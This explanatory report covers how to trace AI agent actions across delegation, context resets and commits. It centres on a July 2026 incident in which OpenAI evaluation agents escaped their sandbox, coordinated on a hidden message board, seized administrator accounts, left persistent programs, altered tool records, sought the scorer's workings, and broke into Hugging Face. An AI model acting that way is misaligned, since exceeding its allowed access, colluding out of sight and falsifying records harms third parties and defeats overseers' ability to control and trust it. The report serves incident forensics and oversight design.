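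Claude Code's rules contain a similar distinction. According to Anthropic, a subagent treats a message from the agent that launched it as direction for its task, but no agent's message counts as the user's approval for an action. R-17 could therefore cause the edit but not authorise it.

### How Mishra and Sharad tested their model

Mishra and Sharad propose a *gateway* between agents and their tools. It attaches the delegation identifier to each call, translates the tool's operation into the common vocabulary and writes a record. If the identifier is missing, the gateway records that it is missing. The gateway creates or checks the identifiers itself, because an agent that could supply its own might attribute its actions to someone else's delegation.

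The main test used simulated records from 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 3,000 runs of each of three workflows. Mishra and Sharad tried to reconstruct the delegations without the gateway's identifiers in three ways: by trace, by time window, and by a combination of the two with other details such as the user and tool. *Recall* is the fraction of a delegation's events that a method finds. The table gives the median for each method, followed by the 5th percentile, which shows how it did on the hardest delegations:

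| Workflow | By trace | By time window | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads from several tools | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Several cooperating agents | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Repeated attempts and retries | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text attributes the 0.79 to the combined method, so either the table or the text is wrong.

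Recall doesn't penalise a method for including too much, so putting every event into one group would give perfect recall but be useless to an investigator. Mishra and Sharad count how many different groupings would fit the same records, and the median count for the combined method ranges from 1,107 to 107,718. But they don't report what fraction of each group belonged there, so the combined method may be much better or much worse than it looks.

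As they acknowledge, their own model has a recall of 1 by construction, because the correct answers are the identifiers that the gateway attached. This recall covers only calls that went through the gateway. In the simulation, each call went through it with a probability of 0.8, so recall over all calls would probably be closer to 0.8.

The workflow with cooperating agents is the closest to R-17's evaluation, and grouping by trace worked fairly well there. Each delegation produced one connected trace, which Mishra and Sharad call a coincidence of their set-up. But Claude Code is designed to produce connected traces for subagents, so the trace may be enough to recover most of the delegation in a single run with tracing turned on. In the other two workflows, the median delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces in one and 55 in the other, so a delegation identifier would help much more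 there.

A smaller test passed real tool calls through a gateway and produced about 70,000 events. The extra fields added 247 bytes to each event, and the gateway added no more than 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Even if this delay were several times longer on a busy system, it would be negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

For a coding agent, the gateway's main weakness is the shell. The gateway could record that the evaluator invoked a shell to run `evaluate.py`, but not which files Python then wrote. To identify those files, an investigator would still need a kernel monitor and would have to link its events to the gateway's record.

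### SARC's attribution tuple

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes another way to record delegation, as part of a system that enforces rules on agents while they run. Every entry in the log has the same six parts:

α = ⟨**P**, planner, executor, tool, auth, *C*eval⟩

**P** is the whole chain, from the person who made the request to the agent that acted. The *planner* is the agent that selected the action, and the *executor* is the one that issued the tool call. The remaining parts are the tool, the authority that applied, and the rules the system checked and their outcomes. For the edit, **P** would be the researcher, R-17 and the evaluator, and the tool would be the file editor.

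Separating the planner from the executor helps answer the researcher's question. If R-17's task message contained the exact change to make, R-17 was the planner and the evaluator only carried it out. If the message asked for a faster evaluation and the evaluator decided to skip the hardest images, the evaluator was the planner. In the second case R-17's request still contributed to the result, but the tuple can record only one planner. Nian and colleagues suggest that when several agents jointly produce an outcome, an investigator should recover the network of interactions between them instead of a single chain.

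SARC calculates authority as an intersection. At depth *k* in the chain, the agent can do only what everyone before it could also do:

auth*k* = authority(*p*0) ∩ authority(*p*1) ∩ … ∩ authority(*pk*)

If the researcher and R-17 can both change the project's code but the evaluator can only read it, the edit is outside the evaluator's authority and the system should refuse it. If the edit also needs the colleague's permission, SARC by default requires both that permission and the authority of the chain. The colleague's approval couldn't give the evaluator powers that it or R-17 lacked.

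A SARC entry contains the complete chain, so it remains useful if other entries are lost. Mishra and Sharad's record normally contains only a delegation and its parent, so one missing record can break a long chain. But if the researcher gives R-17 two separate tasks, **P** may be the same for both, whereas a delegation identifier would distinguish them. A log could easily include both **P** and a delegation identifier.

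Besanson also requires the main agent's log to contain each subagent's complete record, not a summary. This is compatible with how Claude Code and Codex save space in the main agent's context, because the harness can give the model a short report and still store or link to the full record for investigators.

Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. An automatic checker found that every recorded action had a non-empty attribution chain. This shows that the software filled in the field, but not that the chain was correct. The task also has no subagents, so it doesn't test how SARC handles delegation.

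### Credentials that contain the delegation chain

What an outside service logs depends on which credential the agent uses. Suppose the evaluator sends its result to a model registry, a service that stores trained models. If the evaluator uses the researcher's credential, the registry logs only the researcher's name. With its own credential, the log would identify the evaluator but might not include the researcher or R-17.

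OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, allows a credential to contain both. An *access token* is a piece of data that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. R-17 or its harness sends an existing token to an authorisation server, with another token that identifies the agent that will act. The server checks both and issues a new token. The main part of a token for the evaluator could contain:

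```
"sub": "researcher",
"act": {
    "sub": "evaluator",
    "act": { "sub": "R-17" }
}
```

The first `sub` is the person whose authority the token represents. The outer `act` (for "actor") is the agent now using it, and the inner `act` is the previous agent. If the server signs the token, the registry can check that nobody has altered the chain.

The standard requires services to base their access decisions on the main contents of the token and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. A registry could therefore follow the standard and still log nothing about R-17. The server also has to issue a separate identity for each run, because a general name such as "coding-agent" would apply to every run in the laboratory.

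In an industry-sponsored survey, 28% of organisations said they could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor. This figure is self-reported, so it reflects confidence more than demonstrated ability. An organisation could also trace an action to a person without being able to identify the run or subagent involved.

A complete token shows that the authorisation server issued a credential for this chain of agents, and the registry's log can show that someone used it. Neither proves that the evaluator used it, since another subagent in the same process may be able to read the token. The token also wouldn't help attribute the edit to `evaluate.py`, because changing a local file doesn't normally require one.

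Above all, the token doesn't show whose reasoning led to the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) separates two graphs for this reason. An authority graph records who gave authority to whom, and an information graph records where information came from and where it could flow. Suppose a text file in the test set contained a planted instruction to skip difficult images, and the evaluator followed it. The authority graph and any token would be the same as if R-17 had asked for the change, but the information graph would include the text file.

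To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs the task message in R-17's transcript and whatever the evaluator read before the edit. The evaluator's own transcript contains what it read, but Claude Code deletes that transcript after 30 days unless someone has changed the default.

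## Work resumed after a context reset: linking one session to the next

R-17 wrote the evaluator's task message while working from a three-sentence summary of its afternoon. If the researcher had told R-17 at noon to leave the evaluation script alone, the summary omitted that instruction, so R-17 may not have been able to pass it on. To find the instruction, an investigator has to read the records from before the *context reset*, a point at which software summarises, clears or restores an agent's working text and the work continues from what is left.

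### Four kinds of reset

A *session* is a saved conversation with an agent and has its own identifier. One run may use a single session or several in turn.

The most routine reset is *compaction*, which happens within a session. According to *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking compaction, the agent pauses, a language model writes a summary that replaces the context, and the agent continues as if the summary were the full history. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) analyses the mechanism in Codex and describes it as representative of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other popular agents. Anthropic says that after compaction, Claude Code re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the model gets only its path.

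A user can also close a session and resume it later. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* explains that Claude Code then reloads the conversation from disk. If the session was compacted, the model gets the last summary, any messages that compaction did not summarize, and everything since. Resuming normally keeps the session identifier, but an older version of Anthropic's documentation says that resuming started "a new session under the hood", so one conversation may have several identifiers in older logs.

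Branching a session creates a copy of the conversation with a new identifier. Background commands keep running, but their output goes to the branch. If the researcher had branched the session during R-17's download, both transcripts would contain the request for `b1`, but only the branch's would contain the rest of its output.

A fresh session starts with an empty context and a new identifier. Its only information about earlier work comes from instruction files, notes and the project's files. The old transcript stays on disk, but the new conversation doesn't necessarily refer to it.

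The fourth kind is restoring a container to an earlier state. Anthropic stresses that a session stores the conversation and not the file system, so the two can stop matching. Suppose R-17's harness and transcript were inside a container, and at 15:30 an operator restored the container from a copy made at 15:00, just before the agent submitted its training jobs. The restored transcript would not include the submissions, but jobs 5101 to 5104 would still be on the cluster. The model would probably submit them again as 5105 to 5108, and both sets would have the tag "R-17". If the transcript were stored outside the container, it would still include the submissions, but it would also refer to files that no longer existed. Container resets also caused log loss in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

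| Reset | What the model still has | What the stored log still holds | Session identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary, some recent messages and some files | The whole conversation | Same |
| Resuming a saved session | The conversation, or its last summary and what followed | The whole conversation | Normally the same |
| Fresh session | Notes, instruction files and the project's files | The old conversation, in a separate file | New |
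| Restored container, with the log inside | Whatever it had when someone made the copy | Nothing later than the copy | Same, so two different continuations share it |

The run identifier can stay the same through all four if the harness sets it again each time. Claude Code supports *hooks*, commands that it runs automatically at fixed points. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook at the start of a session can save environment variables for the agent's later shell commands, so it could set `AGENT_RUN=R-17`. In a fresh session, though, the hook would have to get the work's run identifier from somewhere else.

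### How running work becomes an orphan

The nightly task is missing from R-17's summary. Suppose that at 18:30, shortly before reporting its result, the model checks the workstation for leftovers and finds a line in the researcher's schedule that runs `build_report.py` at 02:00. Nothing in the model's context connects that line to R-17.

The model might leave the line alone because it looks like the researcher's own work, or delete it as an old task that nobody needs. Either way, the later part of the transcript would read as if the agent had found somebody else's task. An investigator who started there could easily conclude that two different actors were involved, even though R-17 started the task and the full transcript contains the request.

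*RecreationWorld* (2026), a paper on training environments for agents that operate computers, describes an agent that was building an icon generator. The agent found an old copy of its program running as process 3798, killed it and started a new one. Compaction later reduced the context from 241,978 tokens to 23,297. The summary kept the program's architecture, file paths, measured mismatches and pending tasks, but process numbers aren't on that list. If the agent had needed to kill another stale copy, it might have had to guess which process was its own.

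Cluster jobs can become orphans in the same way. If the researcher cleared the session at 15:20 and the notes contained only "training submitted", the agent in the new session would find four waiting jobs under the researcher's name. It might cancel them, wait for them or submit four more. It could also mistake another agent's job for its own.

A missing process can mislead the model too. Aident's *Claude Code Background Task Dies at 30 Minutes* relays a user's report of August 2026 in which Claude Code's background commands received two stop signals exactly 1,800 seconds apart. Other commands ran past that point normally, so the cause is unclear. A later session that finds a background command gone can't tell whether it finished, crashed or received such a signal. Claude Code helps somewhat by including in a resumed conversation a note about each background command that was cut off when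 the previous Claude Code process ended.

### Handover files

Developers of long-running agents often start fresh sessions deliberately. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so it added context resets to the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives this as an example of an assumption that can become outdated as models improve.

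Anthropic described one such harness in November 2025. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, agents that lost their memory between sessions left features incomplete, duplicated work or declared the project finished too soon. In the new harness, an initial agent creates a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the project. AI Engineer (2026) adds that flags in the feature list record whether each feature passes its tests. According to the reading notes *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, each later session reads the progress file and the Git history, builds one feature, tests it in a browser, changes that feature's flag and *commits* its work (saves a version to the repository).

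If each session commits the progress file with its code, the repository contains the exact notes the next session started from, which gives an investigator more than a summary would. But the files describe the state of the project, and R-17's nightly task and waiting jobs aren't part of the code, so a session could follow the whole procedure correctly and still leave them out of the notes.

Prose notes also separate a claim from its source. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that summaries erase the provenance an agent would need to check its earlier reasoning, and that errors can't be detected from the compacted text alone. The paper proposes a rival method, so its case against compaction may be biased, but the problem does appear in R-17, where "Test set downloaded" doesn't show whether the agent checked that all 12,000 images had arrived. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial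 remedy, in which the harness updates the summary at each compaction and keeps references to its sources. In *AION* (2026), a harness for time-series work, a session that finds a conflict between the handover snapshot and the original files must go by the files.

### Lifecycle events

Claude Code has hooks for most of the events an investigator would want to know about. One runs when a session starts and receives the reason, which can be a new launch, a resumption, a cleared context, a compaction or a branch. Another runs before each compaction, and a third runs afterward and receives the full summary. There is also a hook that runs when a session ends.

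Anthropic lists no field for the previous session among the inputs to the hook that runs when a session starts. When a user clears the context, one event contains the old identifier and the next contains the new one, so a script has to pair them. Matching them by time and working folder might not be enough if the user has two windows open on the same project. Both events come from the same Claude Code process, so matching them by its process number and start time should be safer.

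Cloudflare, which runs web infrastructure and offers software for building agents, lists a similar set of events in *Diagnostics channels*. They cover compactions, interrupted work, recovery attempts, and the creation and execution of scheduled tasks. A compaction event shows whether the software compacted the history before or after the context overflowed, and whether the history got shorter.

One of these events reports tool calls that a crash left without results. Cloudflare's software can repair the saved transcript before sending it to the model again, and the event then gives a count of these orphaned calls in a field named `removedToolCalls`. An orphaned call may already have started a process or submitted a job. If the repair removes the call, as the field's name suggests, the model continues with no trace of the request, and the event may be the only sign that something is missing.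 Publishing these events doesn't by itself save them, so a developer needs to store them.

### A minimal link record

Five pieces of information would be enough to connect the work on either side of a reset: the previous session, the reason for the reset, a fingerprint (or *hash*) of the summary, the location of the full log, and a list of processes and jobs still running or waiting. For R-17's compaction, with invented details, the record might be:

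```
run           R-17
session       s1, from line 413
predecessor   s1, lines 1 to 412
reason        automatic compaction, 15:20
summary hash  5d0c...
full log      /archive/R-17/s1-part1.jsonl
live work     jobs 5101 to 5104, waiting       from request 3
              schedule line, 02:00 every day   from request 2
```

Compaction keeps the same session, so the line numbers separate the two parts. If the researcher had cleared the context instead, the new session would be `s2`, with `s1` as its predecessor. After a container restore, the record would also need the time of the copy, and the harness would have to store it outside the container.

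The reason for a context reset can explain why the summary omits something. A user who compacts a Claude Code session by hand can specify what the summary should focus on, and the hook that runs before compaction receives those instructions. If the researcher had asked for a summary of only the training jobs, the missing nightly task would be less surprising.

An investigator can use the hash to check that a stored summary is the one the model received, but not that the summary was accurate. Codex's replacement text includes an encrypted item, so an investigator might verify the whole text without being able to read all of it.

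The log needs to be a separate copy because Claude Code also deletes main transcripts after 30 days. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* gives an example hook that backs up the transcript before each automatic compaction, and a developer can set it to run before manual ones too. But Claude Code writes the transcript with a slight delay, so the latest messages may not be in the file when the hook runs. Copying the transcript again after compaction would make the archive more reliable.

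The list of live work is the most useful part, and the harness should compile it. A list written by the model could omit the nightly task for the same reason the summary did. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a working system that does this, in which a main agent directs others in writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. At each compaction, the system gives the main agent a list of its running subagents, background computations and current tasks, so that it continues them instead of restarting them.

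A harness that tracks only its own background commands would still miss everything R-17 had left behind at 15:20, because the four `sbatch` commands and the command that edited the schedule had already finished. The harness would have to search the schedule and Slurm's queue for the tag "R-17", and use the run's control group to find ordinary processes. It should record each process's start time as well as its process ID. The resulting list goes out of date quickly, so a later session has to check each entry before acting on it.

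In Claude Code, the session-start hook also runs after compaction and can add text to the model's context. If the hook had added this list, R-17 would have recognised its own schedule line at 18:30.

### Session tags on commits

Code often outlasts the session that produced it. Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed a line, but as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the change. If an agent commits under the researcher's name, `blame` lists its changes as the researcher's.

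The simplest tag is a line in the commit message, such as `Agent-Session: s1`. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification, defines a more detailed record that links line ranges in a file to the conversation that produced them and includes the model's name and the commit. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among the specification's supporters. Git AI, an existing tool, has a version of `blame` that shows the agent, model and session for each line.

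To trace a line of `build_report.py` under the draft specification, an investigator uses `blame` to find the commit, looks up that commit's record and finds the range that contains the line. This can fail after a *rebase*, which replays commits on top of a newer version of the project. Git calculates a commit's identifier partly from the commit before it, so the replayed commit gets a new identifier and the lookup finds no record. The draft leaves developers to handle rebases. Jujutsu, another version control system, avoids the problem by giving each change an identifier that survives rebasing.

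A tag in the commit message normally survives a rebase. But if the researcher combines ten commits from three sessions into one, the message may list all three sessions without showing which wrote which lines. Copying a commit to another project also copies its tag, which then attributes the change to a session that never worked on that project.

Agent Trace can also store a hash of each range of lines, so that software can recognise code that has moved. This works only while the text stays identical, so reformatting the code would break the match. The draft's example hash has eight hexadecimal digits. At that length, a repository with about 77,000 different ranges would have an even chance of containing at least two with the same hash, so a match should be checked against the text.

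Tools also have to attribute each commit to a session. The community tool *agent trace cli* links each commit to the traces active in the session and builds a line-by-line record. The line-by-line record is necessary if session `s2` commits edits that `s1` left uncommitted, because `s2` wrote only some of the lines.

### Which session was the cause?

Suppose `s1` ends by writing in its progress file, "Old results pages are safe to delete." The next morning the researcher starts `s2` from these notes, and `s2` deletes a page that the colleague needed.

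There is a good case for naming `s2` as the cause, since it issued the command and could have checked who was using the page. The notes had no effect until `s2` acted on them. But `s2` started with almost no information beyond the notes, and any session that trusted them might have done the same. Blaming `s2` alone would leave the false sentence in the file for the next session to read.

The model call that summarizes the context during compaction is a third possible source of the error. If `s1` had written "safe to delete once the colleague agrees" and the summary dropped the condition, the fault would lie in that call. Neither the original note nor the later command would be enough to show this.

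Recording two links is better than choosing one in advance. The first identifies the session and tool call that carried out the action, which someone can use to stop further deletions. The second identifies the notes or summary that the session inherited, along with their hash and the session or model call that wrote them, which someone can use to correct the instructions. AgentLoupe's labels can supply part of the second link by connecting an instruction file to its writer.

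Keeping the two kinds of link separate limits dependency explosion, even after 20 handovers have linked every action to 20 sessions. Each action still has only one session that carried it out, and an investigator follows the inherited notes back only to the session that wrote the disputed sentence. If the harness commits the notes after each session, `blame` can find that session directly.

The second link shows what was in the model's context, not what influenced it. To test influence, an investigator could restart `s2` from the same point several times, with and without the sentence, and compare how often it deletes the page. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) evaluates twelve models with a related method. It compacts the context of successful agent runs partway through and tests whether the agent can still finish the task. Repeating a real deletion would require a copy of the files as they were, which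 is another reason to record the machine's state as well as the conversation at each reset.

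## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: tracing actions back to OpenAI's agents

Unlike R-17's researcher, staff at the hosting company Hugging Face didn't know which agent to suspect when they had to trace an intruder in July 2026. The agents responsible were running at OpenAI, whose staff didn't yet know what the agents had done.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began during a routine internal run of ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in containers that had no internet access but could reach Artifactory, a server from which the agents installed software packages. From 8 July, agents used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of the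 workers that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some discovered they could leave one another messages on the package server. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

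### A shared credential and self-chosen names

Many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to the package server with the same credential, by design. The server could check that a request came from a permitted workload, but the credential didn't show which one. R-17's cluster jobs at least trace back to one researcher's account, but a request made with this credential could have come from any of a large number of unrelated runs.

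On 26 June, agents used the shared credential to gain administrator rights, and one of them created a permanent account on the server. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server and removed the shared credential from new workloads. This closed one route to administrator rights but didn't give each run its own identity. The agent that started the main message board on 8 July noted that it could browse the server without logging in. Anonymous requests are even harder to attribute than requests made with a shared credential.

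Each run had its own container, so a log of which container sent each request could have made up for the missing credential. Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and traced messages by searching the transcripts for the tool calls that had written them.

Agents on the message board made up their own names, often from their task number, and the board had no way to check them. On 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unintended action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day at least 19 had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. A valid signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not which run holds that key, because nobody verified the agents' identities when they published their keys. One agent also seems to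 have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The names confused the investigators too. They first took "PHASEONE" for a project phase and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. Two agents with the same task used it, and the first handed its work to the second. With a fuller set of transcripts, the investigators could trace almost any message to its writer and concluded that a name usually belonged to one agent.

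### Effects on other organisations' machines

Outside OpenAI, the agents mostly acted under other people's identities. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board, where any other agent could get them. Agents also took over a customer's container at Modal, a cloud computing company. They used an already public credential to store files in a user's account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1. The table shows what each log would probably contain, judging by the credentials the agents used.

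| Where the agents acted | Identity in the log | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | The shared credential, no credential, or an administrator account that agents had created | The run |
| The message board | A name the agent chose | Proof that the name belonged to one run |
| The container at Modal | Modal's customer | OpenAI and the run |
| The account at Organization 1 | The owner of the account | OpenAI and the run |
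| Hugging Face | The owner of an exposed credential, or one of Hugging Face's own services | OpenAI and the run |

Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* relays Hugging Face's statement that the agents never compromised Modal's own infrastructure. Modal's security logs may therefore have recorded little more than a customer's container running.

Network connections inside Hugging Face weren't much help either. The agents installed a program on the workers that read its instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face and wrote its results there. A monitor on one of these workers would have recorded the program exchanging data with Hugging Face's own site. Another evaluation workload later read four of the result files, so it got information from the compromised workers without connecting to them.

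Some effects also outlasted the runs that caused them. Several agents left small programs that reported to the message board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped. Another workload replaced a trusted container image (the template used to start a container) in the package server's cache. If a later evaluation had started from that image, the agent's code would have run under a different run's identity. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

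On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing material that earlier agents had left in the same cache and used it to regain administrator access. An investigator would need to link this access to both groups of agents, as with a session that acts on another session's notes.

### From the first alert to the match

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before July. An internal team saw an agent using a message board around 26 May and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They had correctly identified at least the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to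 stop it.

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the package server. Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had gained administrator rights. They took the server offline, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board the agents were using to cooperate. The finding of 27 June apparently hadn't reached them.

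Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another alert at OpenAI, about unusual use of the package server's identity permissions, led responders to ExploitGym, but nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face.

OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion, and it told OpenAI that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI therefore discovered its responsibility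 by asking for a precaution that Hugging Face had already taken.

The three matches differ in strength. Two separate intruders could have stolen the same credentials, and anyone who found the public credential could have used the Organization 1 account. The hostname is harder to explain as a coincidence, because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research. Together the matches are strong evidence that the intrusion came from OpenAI's environment, but they don't show which run was responsible.

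Making this connection took nine days from the first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face worker, on 11 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face had rejected some agents' requests on 10 July as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face logged those requests, it had a clue before the break-in. But OpenAI was a customer, so the clue would have been easy to overlook among its ordinary traffic.

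### What responders had to find and remove

Stopping the evaluation didn't undo what the agents had set up. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders terminated six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 package-server repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also wiped and reinstalled machines they knew the agents had compromised, and began to rebuild the cluster, its database and its storage.

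Without a run identifier on each object, responders have to recognise an agent's work by its content or by when it appeared, and can't be sure they have found all of it. OpenAI counts the objects but doesn't say which run created each one.

Checking only the resources that still exist can also miss some that the agents created. OpenAI's timeline records that agent-created pods and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July. The agents probably deleted them themselves, since responders began stopping the runs 26 minutes later. Evidence of those pods would survive only in logs.

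OpenAI had to search for the models separately. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, describes how the attack worked from the victim's side. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM 5.2, to help investigate. Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), contains 17,613 logged actions from 9 to 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

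Besides its own logs, Hugging Face used logs that the agents had left on the outside machine from which they launched the attack, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a threat intelligence team. These outside logs help explain how the replay can start on 9 July, two days before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. The reconstruction therefore depended on records that came from another organisation's customer and that an intruder could have deleted.

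The same article describes a third set of records, which the team found in two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents used for storage. The team catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, including tool source code, command output and stolen files. The uploads ran from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues, working from transcripts at OpenAI, found that a large share of the agents stopped around 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't determine. Their times are approximate, but the agreement between the two records suggests that the uploads ended because the agents stopped.

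Hugging Face calls the intruder "the agent", and SC Media also describes a single autonomous agent. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence available outside OpenAI, because hundreds of runs shared credentials, tools and a launch point, and Hugging Face's logs had no field that distinguished them. Investigators needed OpenAI's transcripts to attribute the activity to individual runs.

### Tracing messages to agent runs

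Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so they first had to establish whether they had the right transcripts.

OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but the set was incomplete. When the investigators sampled 15 messages about the attack, they could find the writers of only three, and a later search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced roughly a quarter to their writers. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts that contained the location of the message board. Some of these were already in the first set.

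To test the combined set, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They traced 93 to a particular tool call and six only to an agent, and couldn't trace the last one. Given the sample size, the true share of messages traceable to a tool call is plausibly between about 86% and 97%.

This is a better test than most of the monitoring tools have had, because it uses real agent activity and reports failures. However, OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for the message board, and the investigators then tested them with messages from that board. The result therefore shows how well the transcripts cover the board, and an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the transcripts and the test messages. Messages are also among the easiest effects to trace, since their text normally appears in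 the tool call that sent them. The investigators relied partly on the two companies' timelines for technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face.

The figure of 700 attackers may include some that never sent a request to Hugging Face. It comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to classify the transcripts. They told it to include activities that clearly served the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials.

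Even complete transcripts wouldn't identify one run as the cause. The investigators think the agent that started the message board also prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials. A second agent probably passed the task to a third, which found working credentials and later found the first way to read files from Hugging Face's servers. A fourth was the first to run commands on them. In Mishra and Sharad's terms, these requests were causes without authority, because OpenAI hadn't given any agent the right to assign work through the board.

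The transcripts also support more than one account of the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most agents expressed both. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

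### Missing and unreliable records

The transcripts gave a start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators had to look for moments when an agent saw the current time, for instance in a reply from a web server, and estimate the times in between. They assumed that all steps between two such moments took equally long, which is wrong when one of the steps is a long download. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls so that the investigators could check the method. Storing the time of every tool call would have made this work unnecessary and made it easier to match the transcripts to Hugging Face's logs.

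Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, because each container reset erased the most recent part of the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state. Messages already on the board survived, so two of the sampled messages had no matching tool call. Both came from one agent, which mentioned in its reasoning that there were messages it didn't remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity from after they found the board.

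Other transcripts ended too early. Three sampled messages appeared 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after the last entry in the relevant transcript. A background process sent the last one. The investigators found the tool call that started the process, but they couldn't tell whether the agent was still running when the message appeared. Allowing for these gaps, they estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

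In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, some tool-call records didn't match what actually ran. The mismatches the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but there may be others. GPT-5.6 Sol missed some known cases, and they think this was mostly because background processes are hard for a classifier to follow.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Until it does, the 96 transcripts support Wong and Chen's warning that a declared command may not have run.

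An independent record from the operating system could expose such mismatches, but only if the agent can't alter that record too. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents gained full control of the virtual machines running their containers. An agent with that control could have tampered with a monitor on the same machine, so the monitor would need to send its events promptly to another system.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents regained administrator access to the package server. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. They consider significant changes unlikely, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

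The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for one chart. For this work the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

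### Scope and access

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material came from 7 July or later. Those dates exclude the message boards that agents used during training in May, and the period from 16 to 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI's response was also outside the scope. The account of the alerts and the matching credentials therefore comes from OpenAI, and neither METR nor Redwood checked it.

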